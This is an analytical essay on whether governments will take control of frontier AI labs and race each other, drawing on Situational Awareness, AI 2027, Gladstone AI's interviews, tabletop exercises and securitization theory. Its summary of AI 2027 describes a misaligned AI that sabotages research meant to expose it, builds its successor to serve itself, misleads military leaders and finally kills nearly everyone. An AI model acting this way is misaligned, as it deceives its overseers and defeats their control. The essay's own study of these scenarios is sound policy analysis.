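# State Control and the US–China Race as Assumptions in Military AI Takeover Scenarios

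## The two assumptions and the words needed to judge them

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals of their own gain lasting power over humanity. In one of the best-known scenarios, a government uses an advanced AI system in its military because it fears that a rival will do the same, and the system, which does not share the government's aims, ends up in control. This scenario usually includes two assumptions about politics. The first is that governments will take charge of the organizations that build the most capable AI, or at least direct them closely. The second is that the United States and China will race each other to build it.

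AI labs are the companies and institutes that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. It could follow soon after AGI, because an AI that can do research as well as people can do research on AI.

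### The two forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is a series of essays published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He wanted to tell outsiders what perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, already expected. He drew on public information, his own ideas and, by his own account, gossip. Computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had each been roughly tripling every year (about half an order of magnitude). By extending those trends, he concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and he expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. He also forecast a race with China and, by 2027 or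 2028, a government-led AGI effort that he named The Project. The essays are advocacy as well as forecast (one chapter is titled "The Free World Must Prevail"), so readers need to distinguish what he predicts from what he wants.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, is a scenario, told mostly month by month, about a fictional American lab called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. The team said that its goal was predictive accuracy and that the scenario was not a recommendation. It ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. In the story, AI automates coding in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence that December. The team first wrote the "race" ending, which seemed most plausible to it. In that ending, misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended)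 kills nearly everyone in 2030. The team later wrote a "slowdown" ending in which humans remain in control. When it published the scenario, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though its median estimates were somewhat later.

In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland explained how literally to take the scenario. Many of its details are improbable, as any specific guess is, but its main points are what the team thought most likely, and he named government involvement as one of them. State control in *AI 2027* is therefore a forecast, which evidence can count for or against, and critics can fairly hold the team to it. Millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo. By the time of that interview, his team had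 published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a verified deal between the US and China to delay superintelligence to 2040.

### How the assumptions come apart

State control means government power to decide who works on a model, who may use it, when the lab releases it or how fast development goes, whether or not the government owns the lab. A race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will reach superintelligence first. Two countries can be rivals without being in a race, competing hard over chips, exports and factory robots while neither hurries toward superintelligence. Brookings, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, describes Chinese policymakers as more focused on other contests, over model efficiency, adoption and use in the physical world.

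The fear behind a race to superintelligence is that the winner will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide a decisive economic and military advantage. In the summary of *AI 2027*, the leading country gains such an advantage by default, and the others must seek a deal, go to war or effectively surrender. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin says Washington's strategy rests on a stronger claim: whoever reaches AGI first wins permanently, so the only rational course is to move as fast as possible and deny China chips. He accepts that the competition is real but questions much of the rest of this reasoning.

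A decisive advantage is something a state holds over other states. In an AI takeover, no state holds it, not even the one whose datacenter ran the AI. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depicts an outcome between these two, in which the AI obeys a small committee of executives and officials, who thereby gain power over everyone else. That concentration of power is frightening, but it is not an AI takeover, because the AI still obeys people.

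Either assumption can hold without the other. China already has a good deal of state control over AI. Every AI service open to the public there must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before launch, and more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. Yet Lawfare, which reports these figures, judges that China is not in an all-out sprint to AGI. That judgment is open to dispute, but the rules themselves do not require a sprint. The opposite case is a race that nobody governs, and the historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), thinks this is the actual situation. He describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, limited only by money and physics.

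State control can even slow a race down. In the slowdown ending, the US government takes more control by merging the leading American projects and bringing in outside researchers. The enlarged project switches to a safer design whose reasoning people can monitor, and it progresses more slowly for a few months.

Still, the race is a major reason the government gets involved in both forecasts. Aschenbrenner has the national security state step in as the race intensifies. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, and the White House responds by placing military and intelligence personnel on the company's security team. Without the race, much of the motive for state control would disappear, but some would remain. Later in *AI 2027*, officials tighten control for reasons that have little to do with China: the AI shows signs of misalignment, a private company is becoming too powerful,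 and people are losing their jobs. So evidence that China is not racing would weaken the case for state control without refuting it.

### Securitization

Some critics of the two forecasts think that talk of a race helps to produce one. They rely mainly on securitization, a concept from international relations that means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures against it. Ole Wæver set out the idea in a 1995 chapter, and Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde gave it its standard form in *Security* (1998).

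Their definition has four parts, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lays out with references to the book. The first is a speaker, usually someone with authority, such as a minister or a member of the military or business elite. The second is the speaker's claim that something with a right to survive, most often the state, faces a threat to its existence. The third is an audience, which may be the whole public or only a circle of politicians and officers. The fourth is an exceptional measure, which the normal rules of politics would not allow and which the threat is supposed to justify. The three scholars call the speaker's attempt a securitizing move, and securitization succeeds only once the audience accepts both the threat and the need for the measure.

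The audience requirement lets an outsider check a claim of securitization. Wæver wrote in his earlier chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so." By that definition, any alarmed speech by a president would count, whereas the later definition requires a researcher to find out whether legislators, officials or voters were persuaded, and what they then allowed.

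Terrorism after September 11, 2001 is the usual example. Governments called it the primary threat to their societies, and enough of the public and the political class agreed. The measures that followed included large-scale surveillance, the suspension of some civil rights and years of war. Traffic accidents kill more people each year than terrorist attacks do, yet governments still handle them through ordinary policy, so the number of deaths cannot explain the difference.

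"Securitized" describes how people treat an issue, and the term can apply to real dangers as well as imaginary ones. Some critics of the theory want governments to securitize climate change because they think the danger is real. In the case of AI, the speaker might be a forecaster, the head of a lab or a senator. The threat is that China gets superintelligence first, the audience is mostly in Washington, and the exceptional measure is state control or a faster race. Showing that all this has happened would not establish whether the speaker was right about China.

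### The range of state control

The word that causes most trouble in this debate is "nationalization". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an article from mid-2026, complains that it can obscure as much as it clarifies, since outright seizure is only the far end of a continuum. The main steps, from the lightest to the heaviest, are these:

1. Reporting duties. The lab has to tell the government what it is building. In 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law of 1950 that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters.
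2. Testing before release. Officials examine a model before the public gets it. China's security assessment is compulsory. A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary counterpart, under which labs can give the government 30 days of early access.
3. Procurement conditions. The government uses its weight as a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits on the use of its Claude model, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 it asked for use for any lawful military purpose, as Tsiphorah Fried recounts for the Hudson Institute, and Anthropic refused.
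4. Priority orders. The government decides who gets served first, or where chips, power and computing capacity go. In *AI 2027* the White House draws up a plan to take the datacenters of trailing companies under the DPA and give them to OpenBrain, which goes well past a place in the queue and is close to seizure.
5. A government stake. The state becomes a part-owner. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and Angela Huyue Zhang, in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (2026), cites reports that it discussed stakes in OpenAI and other labs.
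6. Joint management. Officials sit alongside executives and share their decisions. OpenBrain ends up here in October 2027 of the story, with an "Oversight Committee" of company leaders and government representatives.
7. Full ownership. The government takes over the lab's ownership or its full command. This is nationalization in the strict sense.

The order is rough. A minority stake might give the Treasury dividends but no say over any model, which would be less control than a tough procurement contract provides. Governments can also skip steps. According to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust* (2026), the US government directed Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, and the company had to disable both worldwide. The government exercised strong control over who could use the models without owning a share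 of the company.

Much of the disagreement about whether governments will "nationalize" AI is about which of these steps the word covers. A Cairo Review article says, without contradiction, that the United States is far from formal nationalization and that soft nationalization is already under way, meaning that state control grows step by step while the lab stays privately owned. Aschenbrenner's phrase, "some form of government AGI project", would fit joint management about as well as ownership. *AI 2027* is more specific. Its American president considers nationalization early in 2027 but rejects it on the advice of tech leaders, who say it would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs. The government then arrives at joint management anyway by expanding a contract. The story refers to nationalization going ahead only in China, where it mostly describes a forced pooling of researchers, data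 and computing power around DeepCent.

Arguments against nationalization may therefore not rule out other forms of state control. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that electricity, steel and computing are all essential to armies, yet governments have remained customers for them because large-scale nationalization is costly and unnecessary. That is a good reason to doubt step seven, but a much weaker reason to doubt step three, because a customer as large as the Pentagon can ask a great deal of its suppliers.

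Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* say that governments will take charge of AI and race for it. A second position is that talk of a race creates the race, because the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. A third is that governments will steer AI labs without owning them. Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether officials in Washington can override a lab's decisions about use, release and pace, and whether they have done so. Another is whether Beijing is putting its money and chips into superintelligence or into something else. The last is whether leaders who tightened control were reacting to what they had heard about a rival or to what they had seen the models do.

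## The case that governments will take charge of AI and race for it

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner finds it absurd to suppose that the US government would let a San Francisco start-up build superintelligence on its own, and compares this to leaving the atomic bomb to Uber. If superintelligence can design new weapons and set off an economic boom, and if a lead of a few months could decide a war, he expects officials to treat it like nuclear weapons rather than the internet. He thinks most plans for governing AI, such as licenses and safety standards, miss this.

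He describes his main claim, that The Project will happen whether or not anyone likes it, as "not normative, but descriptive." He says he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in an industry, and made an exception for AGI only after joining an AI lab. Yet he spends much of the chapter arguing that The Project is the only sane option. His prediction is connected to his recommendation because he expects the reasons that convinced him to convince officials too. But a reader can accept one without the other, for example by agreeing that a government AGI project is coming while thinking it would be a disaster.

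### How Washington wakes up

Aschenbrenner expects officials to treat AI as they treated Covid, ignoring the trend lines until the effects are close and then doing things that had seemed unthinkable. In late February 2020, he could see that infections were growing exponentially, while the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10% of GDP, in a crude but enormous response.

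Aschenbrenner's other model is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb was possible, but for years he got little help. A government committee formed after Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but it gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. In 1941 it ignored for months a British report that a bomb was inevitable. The full effort began that December. In Aschenbrenner's telling, the government moved once most of the relevant scientists agreed that a bomb was within reach.

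The two analogies support different parts of the forecast. The Covid response shows that Washington can act very fast and spend almost without limit, but closing theaters and mailing checks is very different from running a laboratory. The Manhattan Project is an example of a government running one, though in 1941 there was no private bomb industry to take over. Aschenbrenner also picked two cases in which the government eventually acted. Together, the analogies make a sudden, huge response to AI plausible, but they don't support his claim that it is inevitable.

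For AI, he expects the alarm to build in stages. By 2025 or 2026, AI brings large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work. At some point, a demonstration frightens people, perhaps one in which an AI helps a novice make a biological weapon or hacks critical systems by itself. Finding Chinese spies inside the labs might add to the shock.

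His dates follow from this. He expects the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, a period that has already begun, and officials to start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The Project would follow by 2027 or 2028, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, by 2028 or 2029.

The sequence depends on AI improving about as fast as Aschenbrenner expects. Two months after his essays came out, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that their claims about AGI's imminence rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Slower progress would weaken Aschenbrenner's dates more than his argument, because the officials in his account respond to what AI can do. If the capabilities arrived in 2035, he could expect The Project in 2035, which makes his forecast less vulnerable to delays but also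 harder to refute.

### Why Aschenbrenner thinks the labs cannot do it alone

He treats espionage as the most decisive reason for a government project, and says that security alone is in some sense enough to require one. Training a model produces a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model. He doubts that any private company could protect the weights if China's Ministry of State Security made stealing them its top priority. Good enough protection would take vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and guarded datacenters, much of which only a government can provide.

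The threat of theft doesn't fully support that conclusion. Defense contractors keep secrets under government rules while their own managers run the business. The threat therefore justifies government control over a lab's security, but not obviously over what the lab trains or when it stops. Aschenbrenner needs his other reasons to justify government control over those decisions.

One of Aschenbrenner's reasons is the chain of command. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. Democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the military. Courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept that power in check for centuries, whereas the labs' special governance structures, he says, collapsed the first time anyone tested them.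 He considers it radical to let private executives hold military power and hope that they turn out to be benevolent, and sees nothing radical in The Project.

Another reason is safety, which Aschenbrenner thinks will depend on hard decisions made quickly with poor information. He imagines a project whose tests for misalignment have become ambiguous, so the team must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months to find out if the next model might go badly wrong. The team then learns from intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead with its own intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation is too slow for a year like that, which he compares to fighting a war, and he does not trust competing labs to hold back. He is not confident that a government project would cope either, but leaving superintelligence to start-ups seems to him close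 to "praying for the best".

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to beat China by a wide margin, because he thinks a close race would be the most dangerous kind. If they pool their researchers and chips, they may get far enough ahead to "spend some of our lead" on safety, which separate labs could do only by coordinating. He also wants to use the lead to offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and a promise that nobody will use it against them, if they give up their own superintelligence projects. His models are the wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the bomb, and the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

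Aschenbrenner presents The Project as protection against AI takeover, which readers of *AI 2027* may not expect. This government project would develop tools to control superintelligence and to shut down rogue systems that escape from careless projects elsewhere. He admits that The Project could itself produce an AI that tries to seize control from its overseers, and says that preventing this is part of the job of whoever runs it. But he thinks competing start-ups are more likely to lose control of their AI than a unified project with a lead.

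He thinks the Project could take several forms, including literal nationalization. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between cloud companies, labs and the government, which the labs would join more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would supply the money and some of the oversight, and the Senate might confirm the key officials. He points out that companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so this arrangement would give companies an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction. Civilian uses would return to the companies later, much as Boeing drew on its work on military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

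This forecast is so flexible that it could come true too easily. If any large defense contract counted, The Project might already exist. *Situational Awareness* also makes predictions that a contract between the Pentagon and a lab would not fulfill: the leading labs merge, Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location.

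### What the governments do in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, China's government is the first to take control, because it is behind. In mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. The General Secretary prefers manufacturing and distrusts software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race. He starts to merge China's AI research around DeepCent and creates a protected zone for it at the country's largest nuclear power plant. The merged effort soon uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80% of the country's new chips go to the zone.

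American control starts with a contract in late 2026, when the Pentagon hires OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2, a model almost as good at hacking as the best human hackers, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The president decides against nationalization and only adds security requirements to the contract. They come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing the model's weights. The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

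By May, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models has two months to obtain a security clearance. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their jobs or their access. So do employees sympathetic to AI safety, because their superiors fear they might become whistleblowers. The clearances are meant to prevent espionage, but they also remove some of the people most likely to raise the alarm about a dangerous model. One spy goes undetected and keeps passing secrets to Beijing until August.

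In August, the White House grasps that AI now does most AI research. It tightens controls on chip exports, makes OpenBrain restrict its internet connections further and wiretaps the company's employees, which exposes the spy. Officials also prepare in case America's lead shrinks. The DPA plan to give OpenBrain the datacenters of trailing companies would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. The Pentagon draws up a plan to attack Chinese datacenters. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system. China, afraid of losing, sounds out American diplomats about arms control, without success.

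In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, and the safety team finds signs, none conclusive on its own, that it is sabotaging research that might expose its misalignment. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up the joint Oversight Committee. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down when employees protest.

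The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. In November China is three months behind, and its General Secretary, frightened by his own researchers' evidence of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans favor talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. By the end of 2027, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are consulting Agent-5 for hours a day. AI 2027 describes that December as probably the last month in which people could still have kept control.

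The large military deployment therefore comes after the decisive mistake. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the US in Beijing. Generals who had been uneasy about taking people out of the loop then deploy Agent-5 faster. Both countries open special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and officials waive the usual rules, and by the end of the year these produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms buildup and replace their AIs with a shared successor, believing it will want both countries to flourish. But the two misaligned AIs have designed the successor to serve them, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

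In this ending the United States never formally nationalizes OpenBrain and does not carry out the DPA plan, a point that summaries of the scenario can easily omit. The American government's contract, security regime and committee seats are enough to put a misaligned AI into its military. The objection that Washington will never nationalize an AI lab therefore does not apply to this story.

The US government takes more control in the slowdown ending, where the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Several dozen outside researchers find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, but OpenBrain loses its lead by switching to a safer design. To win it back, the president uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, raising its share to 50%. *AI 2027* calls this "soft nationalization". It works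 politically because the other companies' leaders agree not to sue and to accept token payments in exchange for places in the merged project. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president.

This is close to what Aschenbrenner hopes for, a merged effort with a large enough lead to allow some caution. The slowdown ending supports him only partly, because the race continues. In December 2027 diplomats discuss a deal with China but reach none. Two months later the president chooses to aim for outright victory, and both countries start building robot armies. Some of OpenBrain's alignment researchers beg for more time before superintelligence but do not get it, because DeepCent is close behind. The outcome is good for people largely because the new model turns out to be aligned, which the researchers cannot be sure of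 when they go ahead.

Both endings also depend on one American lab being well ahead of the rest, by three to nine months when the story begins. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind, because several real companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. This complicates state control, since a government can tie itself to a single leading lab by expanding one contract, but with three near-equals it has to supervise all of them or force a merger. A lab that paused alone would also lose its lead to another American company before losing it to China.

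### What insiders told Gladstone AI

The strongest support from outside the two forecasts comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a yearlong investigation by Harris and Harris of the firm Gladstone AI into how a government-backed superintelligence project could succeed or fail. They interviewed more than 100 people, including researchers and executives at the top labs, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. They also visited datacenters with former special forces operators, one of whom described a way to disable a $2 billion facility for less than $20,000. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months.

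They are as alarmed about espionage as Aschenbrenner, and conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. One researcher said colleagues joked that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything in it. A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders knew about the problem but accepted it because better security would slow them down, while the government would punish them only lightly for doing nothing. If that guess is right, competition among American companies is part of why China can steal from them.

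The interviews also suggest why officials might react late. Labs forbid many of their technical staff to talk to the government, and company policy teams choose what officials hear. Harris and Harris heard versions of this complaint from dozens of people in the labs and in government, and they think Beijing may sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does. Like Aschenbrenner, they expect the government to suddenly recognize the need for a national project, and they want plans ready by then.

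Some insiders at the AI labs wanted nationalization before Aschenbrenner's essays made the idea famous and before a congressional commission took it up in late 2024. During an earlier investigation, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside on a lab tour and urged him to recommend nationalizing the most advanced AI research, and he was not the only one to ask. A former executive of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit said that if legislators knew how compromised one lab might be, many would want to "shut this all down", by which he meant moving the most sensitive work out of the companies.

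Harris and Harris mention nationalization, research contracts and arm's-length incentives such as funding as possible forms for the project, but do not choose among them. They say that many of the security problems need fixing even if no project starts. They also have less faith than Aschenbrenner in the constitutional chain of command. They write that the checks and balances of American democracy fail in the face of superintelligence, and that a political appointee running the project might end up with more power than any leader in history. They want several people to sign off on major decisions, legal protection for whistleblowers, and the ability to halt development if tests suggest that people will not be able to control the AI.

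Their account of that last danger is much like *AI 2027*. They warn that a national project might have to deal with AI systems that can deceive their developers, while competition with China pushes it to deploy those systems before anyone has solved the problem. The warning carries some weight because they want the government to prepare such a project. Aschenbrenner sees the same pressure but puts more trust in a unified project to resist it.

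The interviews are good evidence that people inside the labs and the security services expect much deeper government involvement, and that some of them want it. They are weaker evidence about espionage, because much of the supporting detail is redacted and most of the speakers are anonymous. The investigators had worked for four years with a network of insiders, in which worried people were probably overrepresented. The interviews are weaker still as evidence of what politicians will do. Harris and Harris spoke to dozens of congressional offices to learn how far political opinion would have to move, so they evidently did not think it had moved far enough.

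Harris and Harris also do not establish that China is racing. They say the race to superintelligence has already begun, and cite China's announcement of a trillion yuan of investment in AI infrastructure (about $137 billion at market exchange rates, or $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices). But they say only that this investment "could be viewed" as a first move toward a national superintelligence strategy, and datacenters can also serve factories, phones and hospitals.

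### What tabletop exercises can show

*AI 2027* is also supported by its team's 25 or so tabletop exercises. In a tabletop exercise, players take roles such as the president, the head of a lab or the leadership in Beijing and decide what to do, and a facilitator or a set of rules determines what happens next. The team says that the exercises forced it to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing AI. Exercises help with this because a person playing the Chinese leadership will look for a way to win, whereas a writer working alone can make every character behave conveniently.

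The exercises are a poor way to estimate probabilities. The designers choose how fast AI improves, how far behind China starts and which moves are possible, and all three affect whether racing looks sensible. People who spend a day on an exercise about superintelligence are also more likely than most officials to believe in it, and none of them risks losing an election over the result. Even if 20 of the 25 groups had raced, that would not make a real race 80% likely, because the result would depend on those groups and those rules. The exercises are best used to check whether a scenario is coherent.

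Results from other teams' games help somewhat, because a pattern that appears under different rules is less likely to come from one designer's choices. The best known is Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has developed since 2019 and in which players act as government leaders and company executives. Its facilitators based their published lessons on 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported their findings that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms" and that the firms stressed safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. This fits OpenBrain, which keeps reassuring the president. But the race finding concerns companies, which could race each other even if Washington and Beijing did not, and it does not show how often government players nationalized a lab.

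An exercise by the research organization RAND comes closer to the meeting that Aschenbrenner imagines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A simulated national security adviser leads them in discussing courses of action that their staffs have prepared, and they recommend one to the president. RAND begins each exercise with an acute crisis for US security or the economy. Four runs are few, and because the crisis is scripted, the exercise can suggest what officials might choose to do in an emergency but not how likely the emergency is.

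## The case that talk of a race creates the race

A prediction that two governments will race can change what both of them do. Aschenbrenner calls his prediction of The Project descriptive. His critics reply that officials who believe it may start the project themselves, and that China may then start one of its own. They object that he writes as if he were only observing the race, when essays like his could help cause it.

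### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

The critics rely on Nathan Sears's doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), a study of why states so often fail to act against threats to everyone. Macrosecuritization is securitization on behalf of something larger than a state. Sears compared ten attempts to do this on behalf of humanity, including the 1940s plans to put atomic energy under international control and later efforts on biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming and AI.

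Sears found two competing descriptions of the same danger. In one, the technology threatened humanity, so states should restrain themselves together. In the other, a rival threatened the nation, so the nation had to stay ahead. Where the great powers took the national view, efforts to protect humanity tended to fail. Efforts on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons at least partly succeeded.

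It is hard to see both superintelligence itself and Chinese superintelligence as the danger, because the two views call for opposite measures. Officials who hold the first view will want limits on superintelligence and inspectors to check that everyone respects them, while those who hold the second will want speed and secrecy and will regard Chinese inspectors as spies.

*Situational Awareness* is firmly on the national side. Aschenbrenner mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. He uses "existential" seven times, three of them about a race with China and only one clearly about AI's threat to humanity. The scenario that worries him most is China or another adversary stealing an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. He takes misalignment seriously and wants to protect the whole free world, but he thinks the way to do that is for America to win.

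His critics also think his argument against pausing AI development is circular. He briefly dismisses a pause, partly because of the contest with China, but his conclusion that the country has no choice but to win that contest depends on having already ruled out a pause.

Another objection is that building a lead over China to use for safety would require officials to persuade Congress that the nation's survival depends on beating China. They would then have to persuade the same people to slow down while ahead. This second step fails in *AI 2027*, where the president turns down a pause because America is winning.

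Ten cases cannot establish that the choice of words made the difference, because intense rivalry could produce both the national view and the failure to cooperate. The atomic bomb offered states some hope of dominating others, whereas destroying the ozone layer offered none. If superintelligence is more like the bomb, Sears' findings suggest that the national view will probably prevail, which is close to what Aschenbrenner predicts. His critics can use Sears to argue that his advocacy does harm, but the same evidence makes his forecast more believable.

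### The "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, says in a chapter called *The most dangerous fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this conclusion with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the simplest reason for calling the story a fiction, which is that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.

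Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks a race to AGI is under way. But he and the researcher Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, say that American companies are racing each other and using the specter of Chinese AGI to justify themselves. He calls the fiction of a race with China dangerous because it could come true. That makes his view hard to test. If China started a sprint toward superintelligence next year, Aschenbrenner would say he had been right all along, and Ó hÉigeartaigh would say that talk of a race had caused it. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what China was doing before the talk reached it.

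In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI race for strategic advantage* already distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from the risks of an actual race.

Talk of a race could create one by changing US policy. Officials who hear that China is about to win may spend more on AI, regulate it less or cut off China's supply of chips. Talk could also change what China's leaders believe. They may hear Americans vow to reach superintelligence first and decide to move faster themselves. These two claims need separate evidence, because a speech can have either effect without the other.

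### Who told Washington about the race

The most detailed work on domestic policy is *When the chips are down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces the history of the race narrative through advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, and examines it alongside the policies the speakers wanted and the money they stood to make. Lu presents much of this work in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

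Talk of an AI race with China grew quickly in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The military suppliers Palantir and Scale AI called for more defense spending on AI. Between 2021 and 2024, the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million to $1.8 billion, and both companies won large contracts.

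In 2024, a campaign website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan the next year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every proposal it made, including faster datacenter construction and looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that Anthropic and Google also described a contest with foreign rivals in their submissions.

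Besides companies, some people with no obvious commercial motive also described AI development as a race. Under President Biden, several officials and advisers came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate. Transformer traces these ideas partly to research groups and fellowships funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. According to Axios, members of Biden's senior team said privately that they calculated every move to keep China from reaching AGI first.

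Talk of a race continued after US policy changed under Trump, though his advisers are divided on whether AGI is near and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Biden's team had used the race to justify keeping advanced chips from China. David Sacks, while he was Trump's White House AI czar, used it to argue for selling chips there, saying that America would win the race if the world ran on American technology.

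Officials can use the story of a race to support both selling and withholding chips, so it cannot have determined either policy by itself. It probably helps people win support for things they already wanted. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says there is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

The team has strong evidence of who told the story, since much of it consists of public statements, but weaker evidence of what the story changed. The Pentagon might have asked for more AI money anyway, because AI was getting better. The story also did not persuade some listeners. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a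 sales pitch. In securitization theory's terms, Altman made a securitizing move and his audience rejected it.

Transformer is not an independent check on the paper, because Lu and its editor are two of the paper's four authors. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. That gives the publication some reason to treat the foundation leniently, but Lu still names it.

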